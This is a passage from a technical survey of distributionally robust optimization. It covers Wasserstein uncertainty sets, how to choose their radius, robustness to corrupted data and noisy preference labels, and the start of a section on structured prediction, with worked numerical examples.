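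Liu and colleagues prove consistency assuming that the ratio is accurate, and leave robustness to errors in it for future work. The problem is likely to get worse with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, because a classifier can often separate two samples of such inputs almost perfectly. The estimated ratio is then close to zero on nearly all target inputs, and the predictions are close to uniform.

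Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, acknowledge that the original method can be too conservative in high dimensions. They introduce a *generalisation distribution* $P_{\text{gen}}$, which describes the inputs where the designer believes the training averages still hold. They substitute it for the source density in the formula and reweight the training averages to match it. The result is the 2014 method if $P_{\text{gen}}$ equals the source, and importance weighting if it equals the target. In a synthetic example with 5% noise, widening $P_{\text{gen}}$ from the source towards the target first improved the log loss and then made it worse. Liu and Ziebart also allow a different $P_{\text{gen}}$ for each group of features, in case only some have shifted. These choices are further assumptions, and a designer has little evidence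 for testing them without labels from the target.

### Choosing the features

A moment set contains every distribution that matches the feature averages the designer measured, so adding features shrinks the set. With very few features, the adversary can make the labels almost random, and the learner can do little better than report how common each label is. If there are enough features to determine the label probabilities of every input, only one distribution remains, and the robust problem becomes ordinary learning.

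A feature can also preserve a pattern that the designer doesn't want the model to rely on. In Waterbirds, a feature that marks water birds on land has an average of 0.012, so every distribution in an exact moment set has water birds on land in 1.2% of its images. The adversary cannot raise this share, so the model isn't trained to handle a higher one. Under group DRO, the adversary can raise the share to 100%.

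## What if the adversary may move the data points?

Reweighting cannot add a night image to a training set that has none. The minimax risk classifiers of the previous section let the adversary place probability on any input, provided the resulting distribution has the required averages. A *Wasserstein ball* lies between the two. Its adversary may change the training examples within a budget, and larger changes use more of it.

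### Couplings and the cost of transport

Picture the nominal distribution $P$ as piles of sand, one on each training example. To turn $P$ into another distribution $Q$, the adversary needs a plan for how much sand goes from each example $z_0$ to each new position $z$. Such a plan is a *coupling* of $P$ and $Q$, a joint distribution $\pi(z_0, z)$ whose totals over $z$ give $P$ and whose totals over $z_0$ give $Q$. Let $c(z, z_0)$ be the cost of moving one unit of probability from $z_0$ to $z$. The cheapest plan then defines the *transport cost*

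$$T(P, Q) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(z, z_0)\right].$$

When $c$ is a distance, this minimum is the Wasserstein distance of order 1, or earth mover's distance. When $c$ is the squared distance, the square root of the minimum is the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

Suppose the training data are two photographs with brightness 0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the adversary wants brightness 0.3 and 0.6 instead. Darkening the 0.4 photograph to 0.3 and the 0.8 photograph to 0.6 changes brightness by an average of $\frac12(0.1) + \frac12(0.2) = 0.15$. Moving 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.3 gives an average change of 0.35, and splitting each photograph's probability evenly between the two targets gives 0.25. The distance between the original and altered data is 0.15, because no plan has a smaller average change.

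The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the same two distributions is infinite. Birrell and Shen (2026) point out in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that reweighting sets are therefore unsuitable on their own for training against manipulated inputs.

The uncertainty set contains every $Q$ with $T(P, Q) \le \rho$. At order 1, the radius limits the *average* distance moved. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary may darken every photograph by 0.1 or a fifth of them by 0.5. For labelled examples, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use the cost

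$$c\big((x, y), (x_0, y_0)\big) = \|x - x_0\| + \kappa \cdot \mathbf{1}[y \ne y_0],$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of changing a label. Setting $\kappa = \infty$ fixes the labels.

The designer has to choose the distance as well as the radius, and the obvious choices can be poor. Suppose the data are greyscale photographs of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the distance is Euclidean. Darkening every pixel by 0.3 moves a photograph by $0.3 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 30$. Turning a white patch of 30 by 30 pixels black moves it just as far. If a pedestrian fills that patch, the photograph no longer shows one but is still labelled "pedestrian". A ball large enough to include moderate darkening therefore also includes images whose labels are wrong.

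### The price of movement

A direct search over all distributions in the ball is impossible, but there is again a dual with only one extra variable:

$$\max_{Q:\,T(P,Q) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] = \inf_{\gamma \ge 0} \left\{ \gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\sup_{z}\big(\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big)\right] \right\}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of movement. The formula applies this penalty instead of enforcing a budget, so the adversary may move each example anywhere. Each example $z_0$ becomes a separate problem of finding the position $z$ with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty. When $\gamma$ is large, the adversary gains nothing by moving any example. If $\gamma$ is too small, the adversary moves examples further than the budget allows, and the formula overstates the worst-case risk. The right $\gamma$ lies between these extremes.

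One half of the equality takes a line to prove. For any $Q$ in the ball, let $\pi$ be a plan that costs at most $\rho$. Then for every $\gamma \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z, z_0)] \le \mathbb{E}_P\left[\sup_z\big(\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big)\right] + \gamma\rho.$$

Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case risk, which is harder to prove. Birrell and Shen state this result for a positive radius, a loss that is measurable and bounded below, and a cost that is non-negative, lower semicontinuous (it cannot jump upwards in the limit) and zero for an example that does not move. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove it for any measurable loss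 and any nominal distribution, subject to technical conditions on measurability. When $P$ is the empirical distribution, the expectation is an average over the $n$ training examples, so the inner problem becomes what *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) calls a "simple univariate optimization". However, each of the $n$ searches for the best $z$ can still be hard if the loss comes from a neural network.

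Even when duality holds, both sides may be infinite, which makes the answer useless. With squared loss, a linear model and order 1, the adversary can move a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability by a distance of $\rho/\varepsilon$. The squared error on that share grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, so its contribution to the average grows like $1/\varepsilon$, without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) rules this out by requiring that the loss grow no faster than the transport cost, which also ensures that some value of the dual variable attains the minimum. Squared loss therefore needs order 2.

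### Logistic regression with a penalty

For linear logistic regression the dual has an explicit solution. The loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-y\, w \cdot x})$, where $w$ holds the weights. Assume that the inputs can take any real values and the labels are fixed. The *dual norm*

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|v\| \le 1} w \cdot v$$

is the most that the score $w \cdot x$ can change when $x$ moves by one unit. The logistic loss changes by at most 1 when the score changes by 1, so moving an example by a distance $s$ raises its loss by at most $\|w\|_*\, s$.

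If the price $\gamma$ is at least $\|w\|_*$, no move pays for itself, and the supremum is simply the loss at $z_0$. If $\gamma$ is lower, the adversary can push the example far onto the wrong side, where the loss rises by almost $\|w\|_*$ per unit of distance, and its profit grows without limit. The best price is therefore exactly $\|w\|_*$, which gives

$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot x_i}\right) + \rho\,\|w\|_*.$$

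This is ordinary regularised logistic regression, with the radius as the strength of the penalty. If the distance between inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, as in the lasso. If the distance is Euclidean, the dual norm is also Euclidean. For weights of 3 and −4, the penalties are 7 and 5 times the radius, respectively.

In one dimension with a weight of 2 and a radius of 0.1, the penalty is 0.2. If half the training examples are at $x = 1$ with label +1 and half are at $x = -1$ with label −1, the average loss is 0.127, so the worst-case risk is 0.327. The table shows how close the adversary gets to this risk by moving different shares of the probability towards the wrong side, using the whole budget in each row.

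| Share moved | Distance | Average loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.184 | 0.057 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.306 | 0.179 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.325 | 0.198 |

The adversary approaches the worst case by moving an ever smaller share of the data ever further away, and no distribution in the ball attains this worst case. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct a sequence of such distributions for linear classifiers in general. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a worst-case distribution to exist.

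An input at −99 is not a plausible version of an input at 1. Restricting the inputs to a known range, such as valid pixel values, makes the adversary more realistic. If $x$ must stay between −1 and 1, the adversary can at most move 5% of the probability from one end to the other, which raises the loss by 0.1 instead of 0.2. The worst-case risk is then no longer the average loss plus a norm. But Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that minimizing it is still a tractable convex problem for piecewise linear losses such as the hinge loss.

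Order 2 also discourages extreme moves, because moving a point ten times as far counts a hundred times as much toward the limit. For smooth losses, Gao shows that the worst-case risk under order 2 is approximately the average loss plus $\rho$ times the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with an error of at most a constant times $\rho^2$. In the example, this gradient penalty is 0.024, close to the effect of moving every point by 0.1. WDPO, the preference-training method described earlier, uses the same kind of penalty.

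For a neural network at order 1, the penalty depends on the steepest slope of the loss anywhere. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) proves that the average loss plus $\rho$ times this slope is an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. Computing the slope exactly is NP-hard even for two layers, so Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues replace it with the product of the weight matrices' norms, which can be a loose bound.

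### What does the equivalence add?

If the robust method is just penalised logistic regression, a sceptic may ask what the adversary adds. Practitioners have used such penalties for decades, and few would claim that a penalty makes a detector trained on daytime data safe at night. The two methods produce the same model, so calling the penalty robust does not improve it.

It does, however, reveal the assumptions behind the penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues point out that the classical penalty corresponds to $\kappa = \infty$, where the adversary can never change a label, so using it assumes that the recorded labels are exact. A finite $\kappa$ allows label changes and gives a different method. They tested it with support vector machines on pairs of MNIST digits, training on 500 images and testing on 12,000, and averaged the results over 100 trials. They chose the radius, $\kappa$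 and the kernel's parameters by cross-validation. Each cell shows the test accuracy in per cent, first with fixed labels and then with label changes allowed.

| Digits | Polynomial kernel | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 98.9 / 99.1 | 99.1 / 99.2 |
| 3 or 8 | 95.2 / 97.0 | 97.0 / 97.2 |
| 4 or 9 | 95.0 / 96.5 | 96.8 / 96.9 |

Allowing label changes helped in every case, but with the better kernel the gain was only 0.1 or 0.2 points, less than the variation between trials. The training and test images came from the same source, so the experiment measures protection against sampling error, not against a change in conditions.

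The equivalence also shows how a large radius fails. For the two clusters at 1 and −1, the best weight at a radius of 0.1 is 2.2, and the model is 90% sure of its answers. At 0.3 it is 70% sure. From 0.5 upwards the best weight is zero and the model gives both labels 50% probability, even though moving every training point by 0.5 would leave each one on its own side of the boundary. The weight falls to zero because the adversary may use the whole budget on a few extreme points.

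### The error rate under transport

Unlike an f-divergence set, a Wasserstein ball can change which classifier looks best by error rate, because the adversary must move a correctly classified input farther to cause a mistake if the input is farther from the decision boundary.

Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of the training data, and the points it classifies correctly all lie 0.1 from its boundary. Another errs on 12%, and its correctly classified points all lie 1 from its boundary. If the labels are fixed and the radius is 0.05, the adversary can push half of the data over the first boundary but only 5% over the second. The worst-case error rates are then 60% and 17%, so the second classifier is more robust even though it makes more errors on the training data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute the worst-case error rate of any fixed linear classifier with a linear program when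 the inputs are unrestricted. This program can be used to evaluate a classifier, but training still uses a convex surrogate.

### Choosing the radius

The most cautious rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. When it does, every model's worst-case risk is at least its true risk, including that of the model selected by training. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave the first such guarantee for Wasserstein balls, assuming the true distribution has light enough tails.

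When the data have many dimensions, a ball that is meant to contain the true distribution can shrink only slowly as the sample grows. The distance between the empirical and the true distribution shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ when the data have $d > 2$ dimensions, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. For $d = 10$ the factor is 1,024, and a designer with 10,000 examples would need about 10 million. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, the factor is about $10^{236}$. This *curse of dimensionality* arises because a plan that turns the sample into the true distribution has to carry probability from the training points to every region where data can occur, and halving the typical gap between points in a ten-dimensional cube takes $2^{10}$ times as many points. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that no better rate is possible for distributions in general. Smaller balls are possible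 in special cases, such as a distribution with finitely many possible values, or when the variables have known structure, which a later section covers.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, require only that the ball contain some distribution for which the truly best parameters $\beta_*$ are optimal, which is a weaker condition than containing the true distribution. In linear regression with squared loss, $\beta_*$ is optimal under a distribution $Q$ when the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, that is, when $\mathbb{E}_Q[(Y - \beta_* \cdot X)X] = 0$. In the training sample, this average differs slightly from zero by chance. They define a profile function, the lowest transport cost that brings the average to zero, and set the radius at the 95th percentile of its distribution over random samples. They derive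 that distribution in the limit of large $n$.

Their main example is the square-root lasso, which minimises the root-mean-square error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. It solves a Wasserstein problem with a squared-distance cost and a budget of $\lambda^2$. Under regularity conditions, their rule for $d$ input variables and a confidence level of $1 - \alpha$ is

$$\lambda = \frac{\pi}{\pi - 2} \cdot \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \alpha/2d)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

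where $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, $\lambda$ is 0.077 for 10 variables and 0.112 for 1,000, so the dimension hardly matters. In tests on simulated and real data, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation and needed only one training run. But the general theory holds only as $n$ grows with the dimension fixed, and it gives a confidence region for the parameters, not a finite-sample bound on the risk.

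Most practitioners use cross-validation, trying several radii and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out data. This requires no theory and works for any model. But like the other two rules, it gives a radius suited to sampling error, not to a change in conditions.

### Faster rates for the risk

The worst-case risk over the ball is an upper bound on the true risk if the ball contains the true distribution, but it can be an upper bound even if the ball doesn't. The bound only has to hold for the expected losses of the candidate models, and the sample average of a single model's loss converges to its expectation at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any dimension. The penalty therefore only has to offset that error, even if the true distribution lies far outside the ball.

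Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use this for linear models and obtain a radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Their result requires bounded weights and, for classification, a weight norm above a fixed positive value, which excludes models close to zero. Gao extends the rate to general losses. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, there is a high probability that every model's true risk exceeds its worst-case risk by at most order $1/n$. Halving this radius takes about four times as much data, instead of 1,024 times as much.

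The argument starts from one fixed model. If its loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no two examples are more than $D$ apart, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\text{true risk} \le \text{average training loss} + L D \sqrt{\frac{2t}{n}}.$$

For $L = 2$, $D = 1$, $t = 3$ and 10,000 examples, the last term is 0.049 at 95% confidence. It has the same form as the Wasserstein penalty, a radius times a slope, and the dimension appears only through $D$. Gao then extends the bound to all candidate models at once, which requires a larger radius when the class is rich. A standard counting argument gives a radius of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for a model with $k$ parameters. A finer argument, which measures complexity only among models whose loss varies little, removes the dependence on dimension in some cases. At order 1, the result also requires the data to have tails no heavier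 than a normal distribution's, and order 2 requires more.

These bounds let the radius shrink as $n$ grows. Protection against changed conditions requires a fixed radius, which Birrell and Shen study. They compare the lowest worst-case risk around the sample with that around the true training distribution. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than $2D_n + \varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, where $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model class and typically falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 10,000 examples and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this probability is at most about 0.03%. The bound does not depend on the radius, whereas an earlier bound for order 2 grows without limit as the radius approaches zero.

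They also prove that the model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the robust problem around the true training distribution. If the distribution the model faces in use lies within the radius around the training distribution, the model's risk cannot exceed the worst case there, so the theorem covers both sampling error and a change in conditions. The theorem assumes that the loss varies smoothly enough with the input. For a large network, $D_n$ can be too big for the bound to be useful. By the counting argument, 10 million parameters and 10,000 examples give $\sqrt{k/n} \approx 32$, while the loss never exceeds 1.

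Birrell and Shen's theorems extend to an adversary that reweights the examples as well as moving them. Its dual combines the two formulas. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst-case risk is

$$\inf_{\gamma > 0}\left\{\gamma\rho + \gamma \log \mathbb{E}_P\left[\exp\big(\ell_\gamma(z_0)/\gamma\big)\right]\right\}, \qquad \ell_\gamma(z_0) = \sup_z\big(\ell(z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0)\big).$$

The supremum moves each example, and the exponential then gives more weight to those with the highest loss after the move. Their guarantee for this version covers only classification. They cite earlier experiments in which adding the reweighting improved robustness to manipulated inputs. A later section compares that setting with DRO.

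## What if the training data have been corrupted?

The adversaries in the previous sections start from a sample that the learner assumes is reliable and change it to increase the loss. This is risky when some of the examples are wrong, because those examples tend to have high losses.

### Who moves first

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, compare DRO with robust statistics, the field that grew out of work such as Huber's 1964 mixture model. In DRO, the learner chooses a model and the adversary then chooses the conditions in which it will operate. With corruption, the adversary tampers with the sample first, and the learner sees the result before choosing. Future data come from the clean distribution, and the sample still holds evidence about what that distribution was. Blanchet and colleagues therefore describe the robust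 statistician as an optimist, who solves

$$\min_\theta \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

The *rectification set* $\mathcal{R}$ contains the distributions that the clean data could plausibly have had, given the corrupted sample. The optimistic problem has an inner minimum over $\mathcal{R}$, where DRO has an inner maximum. The optimistic problem is typically harder to solve, because a minimum of convex functions usually isn't convex.

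Statisticians differ in how much power they give this adversary. Huber's adversary mixes bad examples into the distribution before anyone draws the sample. A stronger one inspects the sample and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it with anything. It can move an average as far as it likes by replacing a single number, but the median stays bounded as long as fewer than half the numbers are replaced. Blanchet and colleagues cite a rectification set for which the optimistic estimate of an average is the median.

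### One labelling error among four examples

Suppose that, of the four training examples with losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, the last has the wrong label.

| Rule | Weight of the fourth example | Weighted mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Chi-square set, radius 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Drop the highest loss | 0 | 0.20 |
| Drop the highest loss, then chi-square set | 0 | 0.24 |

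Reweighting nearly doubles the influence of the mislabeled example, which now accounts for 85% of the worst-case risk. Dropping that example leaves a mean of 0.20, which is correct for the three good examples. But if the label was right after all, the true mean is 0.50, and the trimmed mean leaves out a failure on a quarter of the data.

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) looked for this effect in COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Two DRO methods, CVaR and a chi-square set, had lower test accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training even though their training and test losses fell steadily. Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss under an ERM model, retrained, and repeated this until 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples were gone. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were accurate and stable.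 Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels badly harmed both methods again but harmed ERM only slightly.

The flipped labels are better evidence than the 1,000 removed defendants, because reoffending is hard to predict (ERM is right about 69% of the time) and many of those defendants may simply have done something unlikely. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may discard good examples and keep bad ones.

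### Trimming before reweighting

DORO, the method that Zhai and colleagues propose, combines the two attitudes. It assumes that the training distribution is a mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon R$, chooses the clean part $P'$ optimistically, and then lets the usual adversary reweight $P'$. For each batch of training examples, the algorithm

1. computes the losses and sorts them,
2. drops the share $\varepsilon$ with the highest losses,
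3. computes the worst-case risk of the rest, and
4. takes a gradient step to lower it.

With 1,000 examples, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and CVaR over the worst tenth, the algorithm drops 10 examples and trains on the next 99. A dropped example can return later, because the ranking changes with the model. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar trimming step to a Bayesian form of DRO.

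Zhai and colleagues compare the exact minimiser of this trimmed risk with the model that has the lowest worst-case risk on clean data. They prove that if the fourth moment of the loss is bounded, the gap in worst-case risk is at most of order $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ for CVaR and $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ for the chi-square set. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these rates are 0.03 and 0.32, before constants. No method can improve on either rate in general, so a chi-square set is inherently more fragile under corruption. For a neural network, nobody knows whether the algorithm finds the minimiser.

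The experiments compared five methods on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments. None of the methods used group labels in training. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with trimming | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square with trimming | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

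Trimming helped in all six comparisons, though some gains are smaller than the uncertainty. On CelebA, it improved the chi-square set by 0.6 points, with confidence intervals of 2 to 3 points either way. Trimming also made training steadier. The standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy on CelebA across passes through the data fell from 11.5 points to 4.0, compared with 0.7 for ERM.

### Outliers in a Wasserstein ball

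Outliers are also a problem for Wasserstein balls. If 1% of the training points lie 100 units from where they belong, the Wasserstein distance between the training distribution and the clean one is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, so the ball needs a radius of at least 1 to contain the clean distribution. In the earlier example with two clusters at 1 and −1, a radius of 0.5 already made the model useless.

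Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, change the distance. Theirs ignores the share $\varepsilon$ of the probability that is most expensive to move and measures the transport cost of the rest, which in this example is zero. On its own, this would give the adversary too much freedom, because it could place a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability arbitrarily far away at no cost. The uncertainty set therefore admits only distributions with a limited spread. In practice the method has three steps:

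1. Estimate the centre $z_0$ of the clean data with a trimmed mean, coordinate by coordinate.
2. Restrict the adversary to distributions whose mean squared distance from $z_0$ is at most $\sigma^2$.
3. Solve the dual, which resembles that of the ordinary Wasserstein ball but charges the adversary a second price, for distance from $z_0$, and replaces the average over training points with a CVaR.

For a loss that is a maximum of finitely many concave functions of the data, the worst-case risk has a finite convex formulation.

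The guarantee concerns the *excess risk*, the amount by which the chosen model's expected loss on clean data exceeds the lowest possible. Let $L$ be the steepest slope of the best model's loss, $d$ the dimension of the data and $\rho$ the radius, and let the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction. For order 1, the excess risk is at most a constant times

$$L\left(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right).$$

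Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. With 784 dimensions and 1% outliers, the second term is 2.8, which makes the guarantee weak. If the best model's loss depends on the data only through $k$ linear combinations, $k$ replaces $d$ in this term. For linear regression $k = 1$, and the term falls to 0.1. The radius must still cover sampling error, which shrinks slowly in high dimensions.

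Their main experiment used linear regression with 10 dimensions and up to 100 examples. In a tenth of the examples, they multiplied the inputs by 8 and the outputs by about −64. The method kept the excess risk low whenever the assumed share of outliers was at least the true share. They chose this corruption so that ordinary Wasserstein DRO would get worse without limit as the multiplier grew, so the test confirms the theory but is little evidence of how the method handles errors in real data. The designer must also know, at least roughly, the size of the small shifts and either the share of outliers or the spread of the clean data.

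Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that this approach shifts weight in the wrong direction. As the radius goes to zero, the worst-case risk becomes a kind of CVaR, which drops the share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with the *lowest* losses. Among the four losses, at $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and ignoring the limit on spread, the adversary discards the 0.1 and averages the others, for a risk of 0.63, so the error gains weight. Li and colleagues conclude that the set is better suited to outliers in future data. The guarantee of Nietert and colleagues still holds, because the clean distribution is in the set and the limit on spread caps the damage. However, that limit works best against far-away points, and is less effective against a mislabelled photograph that looks ordinary.

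Li and colleagues treat corruption separately from later shift. Their method covers linear models with convex losses of limited slope, for which the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball of order 1 is the average loss plus a penalty on the weights. The penalty does not depend on the data, so corruption can affect only the average loss. To minimise the worst-case risk, the algorithm repeatedly averages the training inputs, each multiplied by a bounded coefficient, using a robust estimator of the mean. Such estimators find directions in which the data vary unusually widely and filter out extreme points. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupted, the resulting model's worst-case risk around the *clean* distribution exceeds the best possible by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ that does not depend on the dimension $d$. The required sample grows roughly like $d/\varepsilon$,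 which is about 78,000 examples for 784 dimensions and 1% corruption, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks. DORO runs on them, but Li and colleagues point out that its algorithm has no error bound.

### Wrong labels in preference data

Preference data for language models contain many doubtful labels, since people misread responses, tire, or disagree. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) distinguishes pointwise noise, such as poor responses, from pairwise noise, where the label names the wrong response as the better one. It analyses DPO as a form of DRO with a KL divergence, and adds protection against pairwise noise in a method called Dr. DPO. With $\ell$ for the DPO loss of a pair, the new objective is

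$$-\tau \log \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(-\ell/\tau)\right].$$

Dr. DPO weights each pair in proportion to $\exp(-\ell/\tau)$, whereas KLDPO, the worst-case method described earlier, uses $\exp(\ell/\tau)$. At $\tau = 1$, the one of the four examples with loss 1.4 gets a weight of 0.09 under Dr. DPO and 0.52 under KLDPO. Although its name refers to distributional robustness, Dr. DPO solves an optimistic problem of the kind that Blanchet and colleagues assign to robust statistics.

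The ideal solutions differ accordingly. Suppose 80% of the labels on a pair favour response 1. DPO learns a margin of $\log 4$, which means an 80% probability that a person prefers response 1. KLDPO multiplies this margin by $\tau/(1+\tau)$. Setting the derivative to zero shows that Dr. DPO multiplies it by $\tau/(\tau-1)$ when $\tau$ is above 1. At lower values, the margin grows without limit. At $\tau = 2$, the probability is 72% for KLDPO and 94% for Dr. DPO.

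Which of these is best depends on why 20% of the labels favor response 2, which we can't determine from the labels alone. If everyone prefers response 1 and a fifth of the labels are mistakes, the right answer is 100%, and Dr. DPO comes closest. If a fifth of the people do prefer response 2, the right answer is 80%, and Dr. DPO overrides their preference.

Other robust versions of DPO either don't address this problem or address it differently. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), the adversary shifts the distribution of prompts towards those with high losses, including any whose labels are wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces DPO-PRO, which makes the model less confident about disputed pairs. This is a safe response to doubtful labels, but it can't recover a unanimous preference that labelling mistakes have obscured.

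### Rare cases or mistakes?

Without further assumptions, no method can tell hard but genuine examples from errors. The 56 water birds on land in Waterbirds make up 1.2% of the training images. If up to 2% of the data may be corrupt, the sample fits a clean distribution in which 1.2% of images show water birds on land as well as it fits one in which none do and the 56 are mislabelled land birds. Any algorithm that sees only this sample must return the same model in both cases. Sagawa and colleagues know that the 56 are genuine because they pasted the birds in themselves. Blanchet and colleagues describe a lower bound on the error that depends on which clean distributions the corruption can make indistinguishable, and more data does not remove this bound.

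One could assume that errors are rarer than the smallest group that matters. On CelebA, DORO did best when it trimmed 0.5% of the data, and worst-group accuracy fell when it trimmed much more. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the data are noise. But the smallest group is only about 0.8% of the data, so heavier trimming could also have removed most of that group. Their theorem gives little protection here. It limits the worst group's loss to the larger of two terms, one of which is $3\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}/\alpha$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of errors, $\alpha$ is the group's share and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss. For these shares the term is about $27\sigma$, but the definition of $\sigma$ already limits the group's loss to $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or about $11\sigma$. The theorem can improve on that only if errors are less than about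 a ninth as common as members of the group.

The assumption that errors lie far from the clean data fits errors from a broken sensor better than those from a careless annotator. In a data set of mostly daytime images, correctly labelled night images may lie further from the bulk of the data than any mislabelled daytime image does.

Known groups help, since an adversary that can only change the mix of groups cannot put extra weight on one bad example alone. They help less when the label defines the group. If annotators mislabel 1% of the roughly 3,500 land birds on land as water birds, the group of water birds on land will contain 35 errors and 56 genuine examples. Errors then make up 38% of the group that group DRO is likely to weight most heavily.

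The remaining option is to use information from outside the training sample. Zhai and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose the trimming share, the size of the worst-case fraction, and when to stop training. They also tried choosing a model without those labels, for instance by its CVaR or trimmed CVaR, but no strategy was satisfactory. Checking labels by hand would address the ambiguity more directly, and a person could check 0.5% of CelebA's training set, which is about 814 photographs.

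## How is a graph over the labels built into the uncertainty set?

The moment sets described earlier constrain one label per input, but many tasks involve several linked labels. In a film of a face, the expression in one frame helps predict the expression in the next, and in a sentence, the role of one phrase limits the roles of the others. Predicting linked labels together is called *structured prediction*. The usual measure of error is the *Hamming loss*, the number (or share) of labels that are wrong.

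If each of 20 words can have one of nine roles, there are $9^{20}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, ways to label the sentence, so the designer links the labels in a graph, with one node for each word's label, and measures averages only for single nodes and for pairs joined by an edge. The next section covers graphs over inputs and causes.

### Conditional random fields and structured support vector machines

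Both standard methods score a whole labelling $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ by adding up scores for its nodes and edges:

$$\Psi(x, y) = \sum_i \theta_v \cdot \phi(x, y_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} \theta_e \cdot \phi(x, y_i, y_j),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $\theta_v$ and $\theta_e$ are weights to learn.

A *conditional random field* (CRF) extends logistic regression to linked labels. It gives each labelling a probability proportional to $\exp \Psi(x, y)$ and is trained by minimising the log loss. The user then predicts the labelling with the lowest expected loss under these probabilities. The weakness of a CRF is that its training does not depend on the user's loss. It learns the same probabilities whether a missed pedestrian has ten times the loss of a false alarm or the same loss.

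A *structured support vector machine* (SSVM) includes the loss in training. For an example with true labelling $\tilde y$, it minimises the structured hinge loss

$$\max_y \left[\text{loss}(y, \tilde y) + \Psi(x, y) - \Psi(x, \tilde y)\right].$$

This is zero only if the true labelling outscores every other labelling by at least the loss for confusing the two. With a single yes-or-no label, it reduces to the ordinary hinge loss, which is Fisher consistent (*On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, 2021).

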